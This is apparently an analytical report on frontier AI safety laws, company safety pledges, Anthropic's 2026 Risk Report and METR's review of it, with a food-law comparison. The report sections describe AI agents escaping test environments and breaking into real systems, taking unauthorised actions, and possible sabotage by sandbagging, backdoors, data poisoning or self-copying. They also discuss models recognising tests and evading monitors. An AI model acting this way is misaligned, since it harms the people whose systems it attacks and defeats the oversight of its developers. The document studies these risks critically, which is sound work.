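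The committee also listed what lawmakers had cut from SB 53 to meet opponents' concerns. They had dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and lowered the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million per violation. SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of up to 10% of the cost of a model's training compute for a first violation, or up to $100 million if the compute cost $1 billion. Lawmakers made the cuts publicly but quickly. The committee held its hearing six days after the amendments and warned that some supporters might not have had time to reconsider their positions.

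A disclosure duty is easier to enforce than a ban on unreasonable risk, because a court can tell whether a company published a document, but there is no agreed way to measure how likely a model is to help cause a catastrophe. The duty to comply with a published framework also gives company promises some legal force. If OpenAI's duty to halt development of a Critical model is part of the framework it published under this law, the attorney general could ask a court whether the partial pause in August 2026 met that duty. But a company can reduce this legal risk by promising less, for example only to "strongly consider" a pause, as Anthropic does.

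SB 53 also addresses quiet changes by requiring a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. In 2024, Anthropic widened its exception for competitors and left the change out of its changelog. If SB 53 had applied then, Anthropic would probably have had to publish a justification. But the law does not require the justification to be good, and it lets the developer act on the change before publishing it, which Anthropic's first policy did not allow.

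### New York drops its ban

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. The text, the New York State Senate's *S. 6953--B* (2025), required developers to publish a safety protocol and report incidents. It also limited risk directly by requiring "appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm" and prohibiting developers from deploying a model if doing so would create such a risk. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

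The *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025), from the Future of Privacy Forum, an American think tank, classed the ban as strict liability, or responsibility without proof of carelessness. That reading is fair because the ban depends only on whether the risk was unreasonable, not on how hard the developer tried to avoid it. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, preferred the New York bill to California's law because the ban would give the public recourse against companies that failed to protect them.

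Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amending text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeals the whole article and replaces it with one that largely copies SB 53 and omits both the ban and the duty to prevent unreasonable risk. It also cuts the maximum fines from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

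Cooley also lists a yearly outside audit and special whistleblower protection among the provisions that were dropped. Neither appears in the text the legislature passed in June 2025, so lawmakers must have removed them earlier.

The new Act is clearly weaker by the test used for company promises. A developer that releases a model posing an unreasonable risk, and describes that risk accurately, breaks the old rule but not the new one. The new text states that it repeals the old article, but lawmakers kept the Act's name, so anyone who remembers the RAISE Act from 2025 could easily assume that the ban still exists.

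New York went further than California in some ways. Developers must describe their practices "in detail" and report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the state's financial regulator can add reporting requirements. Large developers may not develop or operate their models in New York unless they have filed a statement identifying their owners and paid a fee. The state can therefore still forbid a release over a missing filing or an unpaid fee, but not because the model is dangerous.

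Two months after the amendments, Senator Andrew Gounardes, who had introduced the original Act, tried to restore a limit on risk. His bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 10456* (2026), would require the new office to set, by July 2028, minimum standards that prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". A public body would then decide in advance what developers must do, rather than leaving a court to decide after a disaster.

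### Acceptable risk in the EU

The EU's AI Act sets a standard for the risk itself in high-risk systems, which include software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets a loan. Article 9(5) requires measures that leave a residual risk "judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and overall. Developers must follow nearly the same three steps as under EU machinery law: safer design, then protective measures, then information for users.

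Article 9(5) does not specify who judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. In practice the developer decides first, because it runs the risk management process. For most of the listed uses, including recruitment and credit, the developer also certifies its own compliance, with no outside body involved. National authorities can later investigate a system and order it off the market. This power gives the standard more force than a duty to publish, but the Act provides no figure or comparison for deciding what is acceptable. A bank and a rejected borrower, for example, may have very different views of what rate of wrongful refusals is acceptable.

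Article 9 does not apply to general-purpose models such as Claude or GPT merely because they are powerful. The Act instead requires developers of the largest models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks". It presumes a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers can use a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply.

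A company that signs the code's chapter on safety and security must write down and justify its own criteria for accepting each systemic risk. The criteria must include risk levels defined by measurable abilities of the model, and the company must add a safety margin for uncertainty. It may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must take further measures, such as delaying the release, restricting the model or withdrawing it.

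One developer might reject any model that could guide a biology graduate through making a dangerous virus, while another might accept the same model with good filters. Both could follow the code if they justified their criteria. The code is stricter than SB 53 in one important respect, because it requires a company to follow its own criteria when deciding whether to release a model. If an evaluation raises serious concerns, the European Commission can request further safeguards or restrict the model's sale, even if the developer considers the model acceptable.

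| Rule | Limit on risk | Who decides first | Who can overrule the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final text | No release at unreasonable risk | Developer | A court, if the attorney general sues |
| SB 53 | None set by the law | Developer | Nobody under this law, if the developer follows its framework and reports honestly |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 | No deployment at unreasonable risk | Developer | A court, if the attorney general sues |
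| RAISE Act, as amended | None set by the law | Developer | As under SB 53 |
| EU AI Act, Article 9(5) | Residual risk "judged to be acceptable" | Developer | National authorities |
| EU code of practice | The developer's own criteria, with reasons | Developer | The European Commission, under the AI Act |

Britain's law on self-driving vehicles gives developers more to measure themselves against than frontier AI laws do, because it names a careful and competent human driver as its standard. An equivalent standard is hard to name for an AI model that might help thousands of strangers with biology.

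### Enforcement by late 2026

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of OpenAI in August 2026, after its models broke into Hugging Face. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General, 2026) announced a demand for evidence at the end of September. Bonta sued the company in mid-November and also accuses it of stonewalling the state's investigations, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026).

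California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes an attack that lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of AI agents. Bonta alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such experiments under strict control and constant oversight, but for several weeks missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. If a court accepts the state's account, it would be treating a false public assurance about safety as grounds for penalising a company.

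The complaint's title page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which are much older than SB 53 and cover every kind of business. SB 53 might not have required OpenAI to report the break-in. Most of its definitions of a critical safety incident require death, injury or a catastrophe. One covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour and only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. SB 1047 defined incidents more broadly, to include a model acting without a user's request in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, and gave developers 72 hours to report them.

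The amended RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so nobody can enforce it yet (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420*, 2026). In the EU, the Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems, including Article 9, to December 2027 at the earliest. But the European Commission's powers over general-purpose models started on schedule in August 2026, and it can now fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in yearly revenue, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

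## Anthropic's 2026 risk report and METR's review of it

Disclosure laws largely leave AI developers to judge how much risk is acceptable, so their descriptions of the remaining risk matter a lot. Anthropic's policy has required regular risk reports since the company dropped its general pledge to pause. Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, rates the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models as "low". In October METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, tended to agree with the rating but thought the report's evidence fell far short of ruling out misalignment.

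The report describes the situation as of 15 July. Its section on misalignment mainly covers Claude Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable model, known only as Model 2, which Anthropic uses internally and does not plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Other sections cover automated research and chemical and biological weapons. The report does not include cyberattacks among the main threats, which Mowshowitz finds odd (*Anthropic Risk Report*).

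### Sabotage, but not honest mistakes

Under "misalignment in high-stakes settings", Anthropic considers a model that uses its powerful access inside an organisation to tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions, making serious harm more likely later. For example, a model helping to test its successor might falsify the results so that a dangerous successor passes.

Anthropic lists eight ways a model could cause such harm. It might hold back effort on safety research or sabotage it. It might hide backdoors in code, or poison training data, to help future misaligned models. It might copy itself out of the company or keep running inside it without permission. It might also undermine other AI developers or major governments.

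Under Anthropic's definition, a model can be misaligned without anyone noticing. It is misaligned if some computation inside it can influence what it does, and a reasonable person who fully understood that computation would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the values Anthropic has published for Claude.

The rating covers deliberate sabotage and excludes sloppy code and honest mistakes. Mowshowitz objects that the agents did most of the harm around OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face incidentally, while pursuing other ends. A low rating therefore doesn't cover everything a badly behaved agent might do.

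### Eight claims in words

Anthropic's argument has eight main claims:

| Claim | Likelihood word | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Models have strong covert capabilities | "unlikely" | Models do badly in tests of hidden reasoning and disguised actions |
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment | "low" | The bad behaviour seen so far mostly served the assigned task |
| 3. Models have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody knows about | "very unlikely" | Four lines of evidence, described below |
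| 4. Expected harm from unknown severe misalignment that appears only in some contexts | "low" | Similar evidence, held with less confidence |
| 5. Anthropic would mitigate catastrophic harm from the kinds in claims 2 and 4 | "likely" | A model would have to try repeatedly and would get caught |
| 6. Anthropic would mitigate catastrophic harm from the kind in claim 3 | "somewhat likely" | Partly the same safeguards |
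| 7. The threat modelling is good enough | "sufficient" | Anthropic tried to think of every important route |
| 8. Risk from misalignment that someone engineered on purpose | "low" | It is hard to do unnoticed, and few people have a motive |

Covert capabilities are abilities to undermine oversight on purpose without leaving signs that Anthropic would detect.

Anthropic states all eight claims without numbers. "Very unlikely" is meant to be less probable than "somewhat unlikely", but it could mean one chance in twenty or one in a thousand. "Low" is even harder to interpret, because in claims 2 and 4 it describes expected harm, which is probability multiplied by severity. Even a one in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe that would kill a million people means 100 expected deaths.

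### From the claims to "low"

Anthropic defines the total risk as the expected catastrophic harm that remains after mitigation. This can be written as a sum:

R = R_known + R_pervasive + R_context + R_other + R_engineered

The first three terms cover misalignment that arises by accident and does harm through one of the eight routes. R_other covers harm through routes that Anthropic didn't list, and R_engineered covers deliberate tampering with a model. Each of the first three terms is a product:

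P × H × U

P is the probability that this kind of misalignment exists, H is the expected harm if it does, and U is the share of that harm that gets past the safeguards.

For known misalignment, P is high because Anthropic has already seen examples, so the term is small only if H and U are small. For pervasive misalignment, the argument depends almost entirely on P being very small. Anthropic gives no estimate of H and is only fairly hopeful about U. Mowshowitz thinks even that is too hopeful, since a company that had failed to notice pervasive misalignment would probably not have mitigated it either. For misalignment that appears only in some contexts, claim 4 covers P and H together and claim 5 covers U.

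Anthropic concludes that these three terms add up to a "very low" risk, then raises the rating to "low" because it has become less certain. But a sum of risks can't be smaller than its largest term. As Mowshowitz points out, claim 8 already rates engineered misalignment as "low", so the total had to be at least "low" even before Anthropic raised it.

### If models can hide what they do

An error in claim 1 would matter most, and Anthropic acknowledges that many of the other claims would then fail too. Much of its evidence for claim 1 is that it has looked for dangerous misalignment and not found it, which is reassuring only if a misaligned model would have left signs.

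Claim 3 shows the problem. Anthropic supports it with four lines of evidence:

- Earlier models, trained in similar ways, showed no severe pervasive misalignment, which makes it "unlikely" in the new ones.
- When researchers deliberately trained models to be misaligned, the results were easy to spot, which makes unnoticed misalignment "somewhat unlikely".
- It is "somewhat unlikely" that the training of these particular models produced it.
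- Anthropic's alignment assessment, a broad set of tests of the models' behaviour, makes it "unlikely".

Together, Anthropic believes, they make it "very unlikely". Some invented numbers show how this could work. Suppose that "unlikely" means 15% and "somewhat unlikely" means 30%, and that each line of evidence alone would bring an even chance down to that figure. If the four are independent, multiplying the odds gives

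(0.15/0.85)² × (0.30/0.70)² ≈ 0.0057

or a probability of about 0.6%. Now suppose that models can hide misalignment from their testers. The first and last lines of evidence then show very little. Even if the other two survived intact, they would leave a probability of about 16%.

A model that was good at hiding its abilities might also fail the tests behind claim 1 on purpose. Mowshowitz still thinks the claim is probably true for now. It may not stay true for long, because OpenAI's monitor caught so few of Astra's deliberate errors.

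Anthropic also discloses that it exposed its models' written reasoning to grading during training. If a grader rewards reasoning that looks good, a model may learn to write such reasoning even when other factors influence its actions, which would make the reasoning less useful for monitoring.

### Catching one attempt out of many

Claim 5 relies on safeguards such as automated review of models' past activity inside the company, isolated test environments, checks on code changes and protection of the weights. Anthropic argues that, for most kinds of harm it could still reverse, a misaligned model would probably need many attempts. Many of these would happen where Anthropic is watching, and it needs to notice only one.

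If Anthropic catches each attempt with probability q, the chance that it catches at least one of n attempts is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

At q = 10%, the chance of detection is 10% for one attempt and 88% for twenty. A model that can choose when to act may need only one attempt, so this argument also depends on claim 1. The formula assumes that each attempt has an independent chance of being detected. If no one monitors a whole class of activity, more attempts of that kind don't make detection more likely.

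Anthropic has found several such gaps. Its models had unintended internet access in roughly 141,000 test runs, and Anthropic learned of the resulting break-ins only from a later search. According to Mowshowitz, the report discloses another case, in which agents had access to sensitive resources without monitoring or restrictions. The report also describes a failure of the filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping with biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the failure lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic introduced the filters, to April 2026. The filters are among the protections Anthropic has promised to maintain whatever its competitors do.

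Catching a later attempt is little use if the first one does permanent damage, for instance if a model copies itself outside the company. Anthropic argues that even then it would probably limit the harm in time. Mowshowitz finds this unconvincing for a model as capable as Model 2.

### Why "very low" became "low"

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) called the risk from the company's models "very low, but not fully negligible". In April 2026 Anthropic rated the risk from a stronger model, Mythos Preview, as "very low, but higher than for previous models". The rating stayed at "very low" although the risk had risen, and nobody outside Anthropic could tell how much further the risk could rise before the rating would have to change.

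In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the risk rating in the summary of its documentation for Mythos 5 and the related model Fable 5 from "low" to "very low", to match the body of the document. Seven weeks later, the Risk Report rated the risk from a group of models that included Mythos 5 as "low". Mythos 5 had not become more dangerous in the meantime, and Anthropic attributes the higher rating to its greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests.

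In those tests, the company had told Claude models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration connected them to the internet, and they broke into real systems. Anthropic disclosed three such incidents on 30 July. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth, from January. The first search had missed it, and staff found it in August while collecting transcripts for METR. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

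Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, reported a separate incident in its own tests of Mythos 5, where it had deliberately allowed internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts of these runs when it published the Risk Report, so its claim about known misalignment left out some of the most relevant evidence.

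The incidents give some support to claim 1, since Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the first four. They count against claim 5, because months passed before anyone noticed them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security, but also to the models' "motivated reasoning" and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

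### Sudden changes and recognised tests

Anthropic concedes four limitations of its argument. Models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes. Their abilities and inclinations may change suddenly with scale, so the good behaviour of earlier models may be a poor guide to later ones. Models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic thinks, and behave well because of it. Misalignment that appears only in certain contexts may be harder to find and more harmful than expected.

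The last two can combine, because the context that brings out bad behaviour could be the model's confidence that nobody is testing it. Mowshowitz adds that test recognition undermines the evidence most when a model is dangerously misaligned, which is the case that matters. METR (2026) had already made this its main disagreement with Anthropic in a March review of an earlier company report. The August report includes a review by Claude, which raises the related concern that Anthropic may have trained its models towards the tests it uses to assess them.

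Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic repeatedly concedes a version of an objection without changing its conclusion. That is slightly unfair, since Anthropic raised the overall rating because of uncertainty. But it left the individual claims unchanged, and a reader can't tell how much each limitation contributed to the higher rating.

### Weighing an unmeasured risk

The report weighs both the absolute and the marginal risk against the benefits of Anthropic operating as a frontier AI company. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, defended the same strategy in an October reply, which Mowshowitz (2026) reprints in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. He argues that Anthropic can raise standards across the industry by showing how to build AI responsibly, and that this works much better if the company is at the frontier.

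This argument is about the company's influence, so it would apply to almost any model Anthropic builds. Readers also can't use it to judge whether the benefits are large enough unless the risk is quantified. For a catastrophe that would kill a million people, a probability of one in 100 means 10,000 expected deaths, and one in 10,000 means 100. Different readers could call either probability "low", and might well accept one but not the other for the same benefits.

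### METR's review

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed for METR whether the risk really was low. They describe their review as "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained examples missing from the public one, and could not investigate the company themselves.

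Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing. METR made minor changes to wording and method in response to Anthropic's feedback, without changing any of its conclusions.

METR's best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July. It attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. Some of the examples Anthropic had left out of the public version also made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

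METR was not convinced that P in the formula was as small as Anthropic thought, or that the safeguards kept U small. But it could still expect little catastrophic harm if the models were not yet good enough at sabotage to cause it.

The doubt about methods is the more serious criticism, because a reassuring result is worth little if a dangerous model would often have produced it too. In an invented example, an assessment reports "low" 95% of the time when the risk is low, but also 60% of the time when it is high. Someone who initially thought low and high risk equally likely would still have to put the chance of high risk at 39% after a "low" result.

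Outsiders can check limited capability more easily, because many people use the models and see what they fail at. Anthropic also planned for such arguments, writing in its policy that it expects an early case for safety to "rely heavily on capability limitations" and to need more support from monitoring and evidence of good behaviour as the risk becomes harder to rule out. METR argues that this further support is not yet good enough. Limited capability also stops being reassuring as models improve, and Anthropic has released stronger ones since July.

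METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict in May on an earlier report, in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of automating research. METR objected that a staff survey was too small to show much and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but it agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. Anthropic shared a revised report in response, which METR also reviewed.

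### What readers of the public version can check

Anyone can check whether Anthropic's conclusions follow from its claims. Mowshowitz needed no secret information to notice that claim 8 rules out a total of "very low". Readers can also compare the ratings over time and check Anthropic's account of the Mythos 5 incident against what the British institute published about it.

Readers of the public report can't check how well monitoring works, though it is one of the main safeguards. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold examples of what the monitors miss, since they could help someone evade monitoring. In April it said it redacts text from its risk reports if the text would increase the risk of misuse, or if it is commercially sensitive and has too little public benefit to justify publishing it. But METR's reaction to the withheld examples suggests that the public version makes the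 monitoring look better than it is, and readers can't tell by how much.

Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that even full access would leave a problem, because companies' safety claims are "far too high-level and imprecise" for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly. She wants evaluators to publish as much of the underlying evidence as possible, so that other scientists can draw their own conclusions and judge the evaluators too, though she accepts that some redactions are unavoidable.

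METR has since gained much better access. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it was giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team, and that it would have no veto over the risk analysis they publish, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). The review of the misalignment section appeared five days later, but METR had started it under the older terms.

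In November, METR followed with a high-access review of another part of the August report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR again agreed that the risk was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research in July.

METR had better access, but the public did not see most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic redacted it from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it was and was not allowed to discuss. Readers can therefore see roughly what kind of evidence is missing, but have to trust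 METR's judgment of what it showed.

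## Why absolute promises are made and why they give way

In 2023 Anthropic promised not to release its more dangerous models until testing "finds no risk of catastrophe". In 2026 it rated one such risk as "low". Roboticists, car makers, OpenAI and state lawmakers have also weakened their standards.

| Case | Original wording | Later wording | Form of the change | Stated reason | Announced? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
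| Mobile robots (2012) | No collision ever takes place | The robot is at rest if a collision takes place | Absolute to conditional guarantee | Nobody can predict where people will go | Yes, in the paper's abstract |
| Factory robots (2016) | Fences prevent all contact with a moving robot | Contact is allowed within limits on force and pressure | No contact to limited contact | People and robots need to work together | Yes, in a new specification |
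| Mobileye (2017) | Zero accidents | The car never causes an accident | Absolute aim to conditional guarantee | A car boxed in by others may have nowhere to go | Yes, in the same paper |
| Volvo (2019) | By 2020 nobody "killed or seriously injured in a new Volvo" | Technology alone will not reduce deaths and serious injuries to zero | Dated goal to partial measures | Drivers speed, drink and get distracted | Yes |
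| ARIA's Safeguarded AI (2025–26) | A gatekeeper checks what powerful AI does | Verified software is harder to attack | Broad guarantee to a narrower one | AI advanced faster than expected, and countries became less likely to agree on gatekeepers | Yes |
| Anthropic's exception (2024) | Looser rules only in an "extreme emergency" | Lower safeguards if a rival is about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones | Wider exception | None in the changelog | Only in a footnote |
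| OpenAI's release rule (2025) | Release at "medium" risk or below | Release if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Fixed limit to the company's judgment | The old way of testing safeguards was "flawed" | Partly: the list of changes does not say that the limit has gone |
| Anthropic's pledge (2026) | Pause if safeguards fall short | "Would strongly consider pausing" | Duty to act to duty to consider and report | Careless rivals would set the pace | Yes |
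| California's SB 1047 (2024) | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care" | Result to conduct | Developers cannot foresee every harm | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act (2026) | No deployment at "unreasonable risk" | Publish a framework and follow it | Limit on risk to disclosure | The governor's condition for signing | Yes, though the Act kept its name |

The roboticists and Mobileye's researchers rejected the absolute promise and offered a weaker one in the same paper, so they never had to withdraw one. The others changed a practice, a goal or a text that people already knew about, and most did so openly. The two changes that readers could easily miss both came from AI companies. Longterm Wiki, a weaker source, reports that OpenAI also removed a provision in April 2025 without listing it among the changes. If the allegations against Figure AI are true, its secret change to a safety plan was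 worse than any of these.

### Four explanations

No number of clean tests can confirm a promise that no accident will ever happen, though one accident refutes it. This explains well why the roboticists and Mobileye turned to promises they could prove. It also helps explain the change in California, because courts would have struggled to decide how much assurance a clean test record gives. It doesn't explain Volvo's retreat, because accident records show whether people die in new Volvos. Volvo's difficulty was that it could not control how people drove its cars.

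The difficulty of verification explains only part of what the AI companies did. A pledge to pause is about the company's own conduct, so its employees can see whether it has paused. But Anthropic could not establish whether the pledge applied, because its tests for biological weapons risk gave ambiguous results.

The burden of keeping a promise is a better explanation for Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, because the company's models were approaching thresholds that could have forced a long pause. It also fits the factory robots, because a robot behind a fence can't hand a part to a worker. It may fit the RAISE Act, whose original fines went up to $30 million, but the governor's condition for signing does not prove that the burden was the reason. It doesn't fit the roboticists or Mobileye's researchers, who had no earlier promise to keep. OpenAI's case is unclear because it changed its rule 16 months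 before it first suspected a model of reaching the Critical threshold, but the old limit might have blocked less dangerous models sooner.

Competition matters more for AI than for robots. A fence around a robot in Stuttgart protects the workers there whatever other factories do. But if Anthropic's model refuses to help someone make a biological weapon, that person can try another company's model. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) says that AI companies' safety measures are less effective if other companies do not adopt comparable ones. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told Time that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*.

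Competition clearly explains Anthropic's 2024 exception and the similar clause that OpenAI added in 2025. It does not fully explain the 2026 rewrite, because Anthropic could already lower its safeguards in response to a careless rival. It also explains the two state laws poorly, because they would have applied to all large developers, not just the careful ones.

The remaining explanation is that companies made promises to win trust before they had worked out the terms. Volvo's goal was simple to state, but Volvo had no way to stop people driving drunk. OpenAI called its own thresholds speculative. Anthropic later said it had known from the start that it probably could not provide some of the later safeguards alone. The terms were plainly unfinished in all three cases, but the motive is harder to prove, because a company that benefits from looking careful may also have meant what it said.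 This explanation does not fit the force limits for factory robots, which ISO published for each body part, or Mobileye's promise, which came with its formula.

None of the four explanations accounts for every case in the table. Cost and unfinished terms together explain most of what the AI companies did, and competition made a pause more expensive and less useful.

### An absolute rule that courts enforced

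The Delaney Clause, an absolute rule in American food law since 1958, prohibits regulators from treating a food additive as safe if it causes cancer in people or animals, however small the risk. Congress added a version for colour additives in 1960, according to a US Justice Department court brief, and another covers drugs for farm animals. If a suitable study finds that a dye gives rats cancer, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can't approve it.

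The clause tells a regulator what to do once a test has a certain result, rather than promising that nobody will get cancer from food. A judge therefore does not need to estimate any risk to decide whether the regulator obeyed.

The clause became harder to apply as chemists learned to detect ever smaller traces of substances in food and more sensitive animal tests identified more of those substances as carcinogens. The FDA also became more confident that it could calculate the size of a cancer risk. Cooper, who had been the FDA's chief lawyer in the late 1970s, describes in *Stretching Delaney Till It Breaks* how these changes drew the agency towards basing decisions on the size of the risk.

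The FDA eventually approved two dyes, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, although both caused cancer in test animals. Cane, in *Public Citizen v. Young*, gives the estimated risks as one in 19 billion and one in nine million. The United States had about 240 million people at the time. If all of them had faced these risks, the expected number of cancers would have been

240 million ÷ 19 billion ≈ 0.013 for Orange No. 17

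240 million ÷ 9 million ≈ 27 for Red No. 19

The first dye would probably not have given a single American cancer. The second might have caused a few dozen cases if everyone had used it for a lifetime. Public Citizen, a consumer group, sued, and in 1987 a federal appeals court ruled against the FDA. The judges did not dispute that the risks were tiny, but held that the clause allowed no exception for such risks.

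The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) made the same argument about pesticides and also lost. It had permitted residues of four pesticides in processed food before finding that the pesticides caused cancer. According to Casebriefs' *Les v. Reilly*, it refused to withdraw the permits because it considered the risk too small to matter. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported that EPA generally regarded a lifetime cancer risk of up to one in a million as negligible. In 1992 another federal appeals court held that the clause did not allow an exception for negligible risks.

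The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that farmers used benomyl, one of the four pesticides, on about 40 Californian crops that go into processed food. A spokesman for the state's Farm Bureau thought growers could probably find alternatives, but said they were nervous about which pesticides would be next. EPA also had a policy of cancelling a pesticide's permit for raw food if the clause ruled out a permit for the processed version, so a pesticide barred from ketchup could also be barred from fresh tomatoes. After the ruling, EPA asked for comments on a petition that argued this policy was illegal.

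By 1993 Congress and the Clinton administration were debating whether to replace the zero-risk rule for pesticides with a "negligible risk" standard, according to ACUS's *Procedures for Regulation of Pesticides* (1993). In 1996 the Food Quality Protection Act exempted pesticide residues from the zero-risk rule, known as the Delaney Clause, and instead required "a reasonable certainty that no harm will result". This standard is weaker for cancer because regulators can accept a very small risk. It is stricter in other ways because it covers raw food and harms other than cancer, and requires special attention to children.

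The clause still applies to food colours. In January 2025 the FDA withdrew its approval of Red No. 3, a dye used in sweets and medicines, and gave food makers until January 2027 to stop using it. The dye causes cancer in male rats through a process the FDA said does not occur in people.

### What strict enforcement cost and what it protected

Under the Delaney Clause, manufacturers had to stop using dyes that would have harmed almost nobody. Strict enforcement could also have made food more dangerous, because the clause covers only cancer. A farmer who gave up a pesticide with a one-in-ten-million cancer risk could lawfully replace it with one that was more likely to damage the nerves. *Regulating Pesticides in Food: The Delaney Paradox* (National Research Council, 1987) discusses this problem.

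The regulators themselves estimated that the health benefit was small, but they could have been wrong. An absolute rule protects people even if the estimate is mistaken, much as lifeboats protect passengers on a ship calculated to be unsinkable.

The clause was more valuable as a check on the regulators. The FDA and EPA both tried to read an exception into it, and private citizens stopped them in court. For pesticides, the standard changed only when Congress publicly voted to replace it. Anthropic could rewrite its pledge with the approval of its own board, and outsiders could criticise the change but had no comparable way to block it.

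The clause never weakened in wording, but it could not prevent delay. A Federal Register notice records that in June 1985 the FDA proposed postponing its final decision on nine dyes, including Red No. 3 and the two from the 1987 case. The agency banned Red No. 3 from cosmetics in 1990 but left it in food for another 35 years, even though the clause prohibited it. The FDA acted only after the Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, petitioned it in 2022.

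### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen AI companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. Each promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately reduced, and to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The UK Government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) highlighted the strongest part, a promise to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

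Each company chooses its own thresholds, so a company could keep this absolute-sounding promise by setting them so high that no model would reach them. To discourage this, the commitments ask companies to explain how they chose their thresholds. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* concludes that companies have set them ad hoc and with little justification.

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists only 12 of the 20 signatories as having published a framework by December 2025, ten months after the summit in France. Six had published none: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight failures among the 20, which matches METR's list if IBM and Samsung count as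 failures.

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) also says that companies' approaches may evolve and that they should publish their reasons when this happens. Anthropic did so in 2026, but it probably fell short in October 2024, five months after the summit, when it quietly widened its exception for competitors.

### The 2026 review

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, compares nine companies. Institute staff collected evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators, from whistleblower policies to safety benchmark results. They also sent each company a survey, which five completed. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades.

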